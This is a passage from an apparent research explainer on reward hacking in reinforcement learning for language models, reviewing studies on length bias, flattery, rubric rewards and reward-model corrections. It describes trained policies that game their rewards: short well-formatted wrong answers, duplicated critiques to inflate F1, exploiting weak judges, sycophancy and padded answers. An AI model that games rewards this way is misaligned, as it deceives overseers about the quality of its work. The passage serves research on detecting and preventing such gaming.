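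The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that substitution caused most of that harm. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Some of that loss may have come directly from shorter answers, which leave less room to work out a fact.

A penalty on every token is also harsher than a cap, because it deducts reward even for useful words. A cap only stops rewarding length beyond some point, so adding a caveat to a long answer would not reduce the reward. After reaching the cap, the policy could still raise its reward through other features. Under GRPO, the influence of those features might even grow, because standardisation magnifies whatever differences in reward remain.

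The researchers also tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-n. On one set of prompts, the first correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On school maths problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them. The second correction did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

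A reward that favours short answers could also encourage flattery, although the GRPO experiment did not show this. In a dataset of 14,375 responses, eight language models replied to people describing personal conflicts in which other readers had judged them to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and prompt, responses that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

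Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve showed that trained policies improved but did not report whether other spurious features had changed.

One proposed remedy is to test each correction on at least two different reference models, using best-of-n or a short training run. Developers should also report changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside quality, and check whether the correction has changed the overall scale of the reward. The same tests would suit a cap. If no response in the audit set reaches the cap, every audit score stays the same and the test can't show the cap's effect. Even the fuller tests can detect substitution only among measured features.

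### When capped credits add up

An answer can also earn too much from several features together, even if each is capped separately. In the opening example, a second phrase with its own cap of 1.6 would let a flawed answer earn 3.2 points for phrases, more than it loses for the error. For the error penalty always to outweigh these gains, the caps on all such features must add up to less than the penalty.

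*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) shows how this can go wrong in training even when every component measures something useful. The researchers trained models on maths problems with separate rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. They added these rewards, each at most 1, with equal weights.

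Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the reward for correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 of the 3 points, while a correct answer that fails on format and length earns only 1. Once most responses were wrong, few groups contained a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce, which made recovery difficult.

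This resembles the brevity experiment by Li and colleagues, who solved the problem by rewarding short answers only if they were correct. Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training. A component's weight rises if its average score is lower than the others', if its scores vary widely or if it has stopped improving. Its weight falls if it has nearly reached its maximum score.

Suppose correctness averages 0.2, while format and length both average 0.95. If the weights depend only on the first of the three signals, with its sensitivity set to 5 for illustration, they are about 2.5 for correctness and 0.25 each for format and length. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns 0.5, and a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 2.5.

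The table shows average results on three maths benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct format | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3 |

With fixed weights, training made the model worse at maths. Adaptive weights made it better than the starting model on all three measures, though its format and length scores were lower than with fixed weights. Fixed weights did help a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which started with much lower accuracy. They raised its accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, while adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%, and format scores were above 97% in both cases. Adaptive weights carry a risk when a component comes from a flawed reward model, because a low or unstable score would give that component more influence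 over training.

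## Why is credit for meaning harder to bound than credit for wording?

To cap the credit for a feature, developers need to measure how much of it a response contains. A program can count surface features such as tokens, bold phrases and repeated word sequences. Semantic features such as flattery, confidence and agreement depend on what the text means, and a policy can word them in many ways. A cap on particular words limits only some of those wordings, so developers need a way to recognise the meaning itself.

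### Flattery has no unit

Suppose developers want to give credit for at most two compliments per answer. "Your plan is clever, original and brave" is one sentence with three complimentary adjectives, so whether it exceeds the cap depends on the counting rule. If the rule counts sentences, the policy can put more praise into each one. If it counts adjectives, the policy can praise without them, as in "I wish I had thought of this". An answer can also flatter by leaving out an obvious criticism, in which case there are no words for a program to count.

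Flattery can also grow stronger without becoming more frequent. "This is a good plan" and "This is the best plan I have ever read" each contain one compliment. If the reward model gives 0.3 points for the first and 1.5 for the second, a rule that credits only one compliment per answer still lets the policy earn five times as much by exaggerating.

A judge model could instead rate flattery from 0 to 10, and developers could cap the credit at a rating of 3. But unlike the steps in a count, the step from 2 to 3 may differ in size from the step from 7 to 8, and another judge model might give a 5 to an answer that the first rated 3. The right limit also depends on the conversation, since "This is excellent work" is flattery if the essay is poor but accurate if it is very good.

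OpenAI faced this measurement problem with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Capping flattery would have required a way to measure it, and the company had no deployment test for it.

Capping the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have been simpler, because OpenAI had added it as a separate signal. The cap would have limited how far the ratings could outweigh the other rewards, without anyone having to define flattery. But users also give a thumbs-up to answers that are simply good, so the cap would have limited credit for those too. It would not have affected any flattery that the other rewards encouraged.

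### The goblin case

A habit that shows up as a single word looks much easier to cap. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI later found that the habit was strongest among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which included instructions to use playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

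To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the responses with either word. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of responses, and OpenAI does not say how much higher the scores were. These responses may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison does not separate credit for the word from credit for the style.

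OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's responses as examples for later training, which teaches the habit again. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

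OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Training of GPT-5.5 had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction against such metaphors to Codex, its coding tool.

A cap on credit for the word "goblin" would have limited repetition within an answer, but most of the problem was that so many answers mentioned a goblin at all. Suppose the first mention earns 0.5 points and later ones earn nothing, and one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers mentions a goblin. With β, the weight of the KL penalty, at 0.1, the optimal policy mentions a goblin in 13% of its answers, and only a cap of zero would remove the incentive.

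Even if credit for "goblin" had been capped at zero, the model would still have received credit for mentioning other creatures. OpenAI's search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as verbal tics, whereas most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A longer list of banned words therefore catches more of the tics but also more legitimate uses. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction for Codex, which names six creatures and adds "or other animals or creatures", with an exception for relevant mentions. So the instruction had to describe a meaning, and it relies on a language model to judge what is relevant.

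A cap on the reward also would not have changed the fine-tuning examples that already contained the words. Removing the whole reward signal ended the credit for every creature at once, including those nobody had listed, but it also gave up whatever the signal taught the model about being playful.

### Which biases can a simple correction remove?

Developers may not need to list words if they can find the meaning in the reward model's internal activity. Fein and colleagues, who found that some newer reward models penalise length, also tested five reward models for other biases and tried to remove them without retraining. Their results are the most direct evidence on which features a simple correction can handle. For hedging, meaning expressions of uncertainty, the method works as follows:

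1. Write pairs of answers that differ only in the feature, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12".
2. Record h, the list of numbers with which the reward model represents each answer just before its final step. Subtract the average h of the plain answers from that of the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p.
3. For any new answer, calculate p·h, which measures how far the answer lies along that direction, and replace h with h − α(p·h)p. The correction removes this part completely when α is 1 and half of it when α is 0.5.

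If the reward model's last step is linear, with r = w·h + b, the correction lowers the score by α(p·h)(w·p). For example, if p·h is 4 and w·p is 0.5, the feature adds 2 points, and a full correction (α = 1) removes both. A developer could turn this into a cap by removing only the part of p·h above 1, which would leave 0.5 points. Fein and colleagues did not test a cap, but a cap would depend on the same direction, so it would probably fail where their correction fails.

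The table shows the reward models' biases. The length gap is the percentage-point change in how often a reward model prefers a correct maths answer to a wrong one when the correct answer is padded. The hedging loss is how many points accuracy falls when the correct answer is hedged, averaged over four sets of questions. The last two columns show how often the reward model prefers a response that agrees with the user's suggested answer.

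| Reward model | Length gap, before → after correction | Hedging loss, before → after correction | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
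| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The correction removed most of the length gap in four models, including DeBERTa, the only one that favoured padding. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the change was too small to be statistically clear.

Hedging lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points before the correction and by almost nothing after it. The original models also tended to score a blunt wrong answer higher than a hedged version of it. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time before the correction and 47.1% after it.

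The correction makes the scores worse when the reward model can already distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In such cases, the four newer models scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one 85% to 100% of the time before the correction, depending on the model and the questions, but only 55% to 77% of the time after it. A policy trained on the corrected scores might therefore learn to hedge answers that it should state plainly.

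Hedging is a matter of meaning, so the distinction between simple and complex biases does not match the distinction between wording and meaning. The researchers built the direction from a single stock phrase, but it seems to capture more than that phrase. They had GPT-5.1 rate the answers in the benchmark RewardBench 2 on which the original and corrected reward models disagreed. The answers that the corrected models preferred expressed significantly more uncertainty, although they did not follow a template.

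### When the credit is partly deserved

Confidence is harder to correct because it can be informative. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label earned the correct answer the highest reward. They then checked whether the reward model favoured higher confidence on questions where it ranked the answers correctly. The table shows this correlation, which would be high for a well-calibrated reward model.

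| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

A full correction doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the other two reward models. Some of the credit these two gave for confidence was apparently deserved, and the correction removed that too. The best correction strength differs between reward models, so developers have to measure the effect for each one.

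Agreement with the user overlaps with quality even more. The test of agreement included only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always sided with users who were right, but it also sided with users who were wrong on 58.3% of questions.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction for agreement but could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm. They conclude that the reward models represent agreement along the same direction as useful information.

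Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer 1.5 points above a wrong one, and 1.2 of those points come from a direction that also represents agreement with the user. If the user suggests the wrong answer, that direction adds 2 points to its score and puts it 0.5 ahead. Removing the direction takes away both the 2 points and the 1.2, which leaves the correct answer only 0.3 ahead. A slight preference for some other feature of the wrong answer could then reverse the order.

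Agreement can also be sensible when the reward model cannot identify the correct answer on its own, because the user's suggestion is a useful clue. The researchers left such questions out of their test for this reason, but a cap on agreement in training would also apply to them.

The fourth bias, for or against the style of particular language models, has no obvious name in ordinary language. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a response is under one language model than under a panel of others, and whether reward rises or falls with this difference. Across ten language models and 4,800 responses, the average size of the correlation was weak for each reward model, between 0.08 and 0.12. For some individual language models, however, it was between 0.2 and 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks. Fein and colleagues argue that this bias is hard to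 correct because style is entangled with content and the signal can come from several sources that vary with the prompt.

The corrections that worked barely reduced the reward models' general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction. Using the length correction to choose the best of 64 answers to maths problems raised accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

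No policy was trained on the corrected scores. Training is a harder test because a policy might learn to sound confident in a way that the measured direction does not detect, or switch to another feature that the reward model still favours. The results show that a direction can separate some meanings in existing answers, but they do not show that it will keep doing so while a policy adapts to it.

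### Recognising repeated meaning

A judge model can check directly for repeated meaning, but a policy can exploit the judge's mistakes too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, encountered this problem while training generative reward models, which write critiques of two responses and then choose the better one. In this experiment, the generative reward model was the policy, and its reward depended on both its critiques and its choice.

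A model can make the right choice for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave flawed critiques in 26% of the cases in which it chose correctly. To reward sound critiques, the researchers gave a correct choice 1 point, plus a bonus if the critiques made the same main arguments as a human critique of the same responses. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared the arguments.

The first version measured recall, the share of the human's arguments that the policy's critiques covered. The policy learned to write too many critiques, because an extra critique might match another argument and could never lower the score. The training reward rose, but benchmark performance fell.

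The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the policy's critiques that match:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score penalises irrelevant critiques, and the bonus was bounded because any score above 0.5 earned the same fixed amount. In long runs, the policy still began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct choices fell.

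The researchers do not explain why repetition increased the reward, but the judge may have counted every copy. Suppose a human makes three arguments and the policy writes six critiques, two of which match. Precision is 2/6, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.44, so there is no bonus. If the policy writes each matching critique twice, precision rises to 4/8 and recall stays the same. F1 is now 0.57, and the policy earns the full bonus without adding anything new.

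The researchers responded by telling the judge to check first whether the model had repeated the same arguments. They do not report whether this solved the problem. Identical critiques are also the easiest repetition to catch, since a program could delete the copies. A policy could instead write "The answer gives no dates" and then "Readers never learn when any of this happened". The judge must identify these as the same point to avoid crediting it twice. It must also treat "The date is missing" and "The date is wrong" as different criticisms, or the limit will withhold deserved credit.

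Much of this difficulty did not arise in the emotion-recognition task because its answers were single words, which the researchers could sort into groups of synonyms. Nobody can prepare such groups for every argument a critique might make.

The study also tested GPT-5-mini as a judge on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, it was right 49% of the time. When it compared the main arguments with a human critique, it was right 86% of the time. It still got 7 of the 49 wrong, and training tends to favour critiques that benefit from such errors.

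Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a separate model to predict the reward for critiques that had no human reference. This model's accuracy gradually fell as the policy's critiques changed, unless they kept updating it on new critiques from the policy. A detector that works at the start of training may therefore need regular correction, and so may the reward model itself.

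### Correcting the reward model instead

Some researchers would rather correct the reward model than bound its score. In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. If annotators reject answers that flatter too much, the new reward model can learn where the credit should stop, without anyone having to name the feature, choose a unit or decide on a cap.

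Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model, which supplied the preference labels, had 7 billion. In each round, they collected preferences on answers to 1,000 instructions. The KL penalty was extremely weak (β = 0.0001), so a policy 200 nats from the reference model lost only 0.02 points.

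In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference model kept a positive gold reward even at such distances. The proxy and gold rewards moved closer together with each round, but most methods improved little after the third. Every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

The flattening has the shape Gao and colleagues predicted but did not test, with the extra gain growing as the logarithm of the number of rounds. By this formula, a second round would add 0.69 units, a third 0.41 and a fourth 0.29. Wolf and colleagues did not fit the formula, so the agreement is only rough.

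Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. Starting each round from the reference model was also much safer than continuing with the previous policy, because a policy that had already overoptimised was hard to repair, even with a better reward model. When the researchers kept training such a policy, its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

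Wolf and colleagues used small models and simulated annotators, so the number of useful rounds may differ in practice. Their gold reward model labelled every new comparison by the same standard they used to measure success. Iterated RLHF can correct only the faults that annotators recognise and mark down, and real annotators may share the trained reward model's bias. In trials of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, users preferred the version that flattered them, and more comparisons of that kind would have strengthened the reward for flattery.

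### Updating the reward model at every step

Collecting new comparisons takes time, and the policy can exploit a flaw until the next round begins. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers with apologies. The policy exploited this and kept apologising until training collapsed. The paper gives no figures for the case, but it shows the usual difficulty with limiting credit for meaning. A filter for "sorry" would miss "I regret the confusion", and some apologies are appropriate.

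The R2M method updates the reward model at every training step. The reward model receives both the text of an answer and the policy's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the policy produces while processing that answer. R2M's developers sorted responses by hand according to whether they exploited the reward. The average similarity of the hidden states was 0.67 among exploitative responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. The hidden states therefore contain information that could help a reward model recognise exploitation, even when the wording varies.

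To limit computation, R2M leaves most of the reward model unchanged and trains only the final scoring layer and a small module that takes the hidden states as input. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. An additional loss term widens the differences between scores, whereas saturation shrinks them.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2 and are adjusted for length.

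| Reward model during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Frozen, after extra training on labelled pairs | 30.5% |
| Updated scoring layer, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

The poor result with noise suggests that the gain comes from useful information in the hidden states, not merely from a larger reward model. The policy's answers also became slightly shorter. On a separate test of 1,024 preference pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

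But R2M does not collect any new human judgements. If an apologetic answer gets the highest score in its group, the method labels it the winner and trains the reward model to prefer it even more strongly. The hidden states may prevent this by changing which answer scores highest, but this isn't guaranteed. Huang and colleagues show better win rates and a more accurate reward model, but do not measure whether R2M reduces particular habits such as apologising.

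Correcting and bounding can also work together. A bound limits what the policy can gain from a flaw before the next correction, and new human comparisons can reveal flaws whose effects the bound has only limited. R2M is harder to combine with saturation because it widens the differences between high scores that saturation narrows.

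## Do checklists of yes-or-no criteria solve the problem?

A rubric seems to bound the credit for meaning directly. For each prompt, developers or a language model write a list of criteria, such as "tells the patient to see a doctor today", and a judge model checks whether a response meets each one. The policy can phrase the advice in any way, but giving it ten times earns no more than giving it once. This applies presence scoring to meanings without anyone having to choose a unit of meaning.

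The usual reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets:

R = clip( Σ wᵢ · sᵢ / Σ₊ wᵢ ), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge decides the response meets criterion i and 0 if not, wᵢ is the criterion's weight, and Σ₊ adds up only the positive weights. Criteria with negative weights describe things a response should avoid. Clipping changes the score only at the bottom of the range, when penalties exceed credits, because the credits can't exceed the sum of the positive weights.

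A rubric therefore bounds both the credit for each criterion and the score of the whole response. Some evidence suggests that this helps. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such judges, cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. But several other studies from 2026 show that policies overoptimise rubric rewards too.

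### Easy points can outweigh the one that matters

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Brief answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen urgently | 4 | Yes | No |
| Lists danger signs | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Mentions fluids | 2 | No | Yes |
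| Suggests ways to keep the baby comfortable | 2 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 6/12 = 0.50 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

The long answer scores higher even though it leaves out what the parent most needs to know. Repetition adds nothing to its score, but it meets three easy criteria that the brief answer does not. The brief answer would score higher only if the urgent advice had a weight of more than 6, the total weight of those three criteria. The same condition applies to features with separate caps.

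### Quality still rises and then falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with learned reward models. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters under GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to check the criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to prompts outside the training data. Policies trained on medical prompts answered questions from HealthBench-Hard, which has physician-written rubrics, and those trained on science prompts answered questions from ResearchQA.

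Both judges' scores rose at first. For the largest model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Greater strictness could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

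The comparison cannot rule out the possibility that the stronger judge's errors change as the policy changes. But the answers also suggest a real decline. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. By then, the largest policy was earning about 98% of the maximum reward in its medical training domain, so nearly reaching the maximum had not stopped the decline. One possible reason is that GRPO magnifies the small differences in reward that remain.

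### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

Some of the false gains come from the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in separate runs. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training.

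Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers can therefore be far lower than the share of errors among the credits a policy gains in training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

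The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- The judge accepted part of a criterion that asked for several things, such as danger signs without the reasons for them (36.0%).
- It treated something unstated as if the answer had said it (34.6%).
- It accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point (29.4%).

The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Yes-or-no scoring can reward partial answers more, because a judge that accepts an answer meeting half of a criterion gives it full credit. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar error "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score for a criterion even though the required information or action is missing. Its remedy of adding explicit checks for that content and adapting the rubric improved results on medical tasks.

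*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers deliberately give the judge known biases to see when a policy starts to exploit them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task.

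Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap should shrink as long as the policy is learning to meet the rubric's criteria. How far the gap had shrunk correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in those scores. The weak judge's score couldn't be used to decide when to stop, because it rose almost to the end of training.

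### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make the judge's errors harder to exploit by changing the rubric at every step. Their method randomly removes some of each prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and scores the response on the rest. All the responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

Dropout scales the average incentive for every criterion by the same factor, but it makes the reward for a narrow advantage less reliable. Suppose all criteria have equal weight and each has an independent one-half chance of being dropped. One response leads the group average by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. After dropout, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the narrow lead and 0.16 for the broad one. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a noisier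 reward than a general improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition, not an established explanation.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Dropout | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

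Dropout barely changed the best score but reduced the later decline. On science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Like PAR, dropout mainly keeps a policy good for longer. Gains were less consistent in smaller models, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

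Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can keep rewarding a trick after another is removed. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved the stronger judge's scores in both domains at every model size. Duplicates also reward the same point several times, although the method is meant to reward each point only once.

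### Making criteria hold together

Even a judge that makes no mistakes would prefer the long answer about the baby's fever. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem in medical training runs with Qwen3 models. It measures coverage, the score on HealthBench's own detailed rubrics, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the training did not use. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge for both scores.

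Training on the weighted sum raised the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's responses in 66% and 94% of medical comparisons.

The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same change as from a harmless paraphrase. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed a sample of 500 prompts and found about 26 criteria per rubric, so at equal weights an answer that missed a decision would lose less than 4% of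 the reward.

The remedy divides each rubric into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward rises with the probability of meeting criterion i at the rate

(weight of the group / total weight) × (probability of meeting all the others in the group).

Suppose the three home-care criteria in the fever example form a group with half the total weight. If a policy meets each of the other two 50% of the time, improving on the third is worth 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the same improvement is worth 0.405. Under the weighted sum, the improvement is always worth 2/12, or 0.167. Grouping therefore gives little reward for meeting scattered criteria and much more for completing a group.

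The full method, ProRubric, also has a language model rewrite each group as a single description with a failure clause. This clause names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The table compares several rewards for the smaller model, with results averaged over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
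| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that adding up separate criteria caused part of the damage. It does not show that all-or-nothing groups are the best alternative, because asking the judge for one overall score on the whole checklist worked just as well. Using a single group of criteria also gave the model less to learn from, because in about two thirds of the GRPO groups every answer received the same reward.

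Every reinforcement learning run that kept learning still ended far below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can still raise the total, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning.

The harm also depends on the subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered there too.

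### Gating on essential criteria

Another solution is a gate, which gives no reward unless the response meets the criteria marked as essential. The table applies both methods to the fever example. One group contains the urgent advice and danger signs, and the other contains the three home-care criteria. For the gate, only the urgent advice is essential.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Groups | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
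| Brief: urgent advice and danger signs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long: everything except urgent advice | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Urgent advice only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

Grouping removes the long answer's lead but only produces a tie, because the home-care group still counts at full weight. Grouping also gives no credit for urgent advice without danger signs. The gate ranks the answers sensibly, but only because someone knew which criterion was essential. If every response in a GRPO group fails an essential criterion, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

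Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gated reward to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images and text. The reward is 0 if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum of the response's scores on all criteria.

They also reduced the judge model's role to scoring criteria that have no definite answer. When a criterion does have one, such as a time or a position in an image, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two.

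With three sets of training data, the method achieved average scores of 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when only the final answer was rewarded. Several parts of the reward differed in these comparisons, so the results do not show how much the gate contributed. Many of the tasks also have answers that a program can check, which makes them easier to protect from overoptimisation than medical advice.

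### Charging for unnecessary content

Gates and groups control how credits combine, but most rubrics still give little reason to leave anything out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics went to criteria that rewarded including something, while 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or whether the response avoided something. Listing useful facts is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble.

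Even with the strong judge, the policy learned to write answers that fitted the rubric better but were worse overall. On medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer 85.8% of the time when using the rubric, but without it preferred the untrained model's answer 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The researchers trained only one policy in each setting, and they showed only that the shortage of penalties was correlated with the decline.

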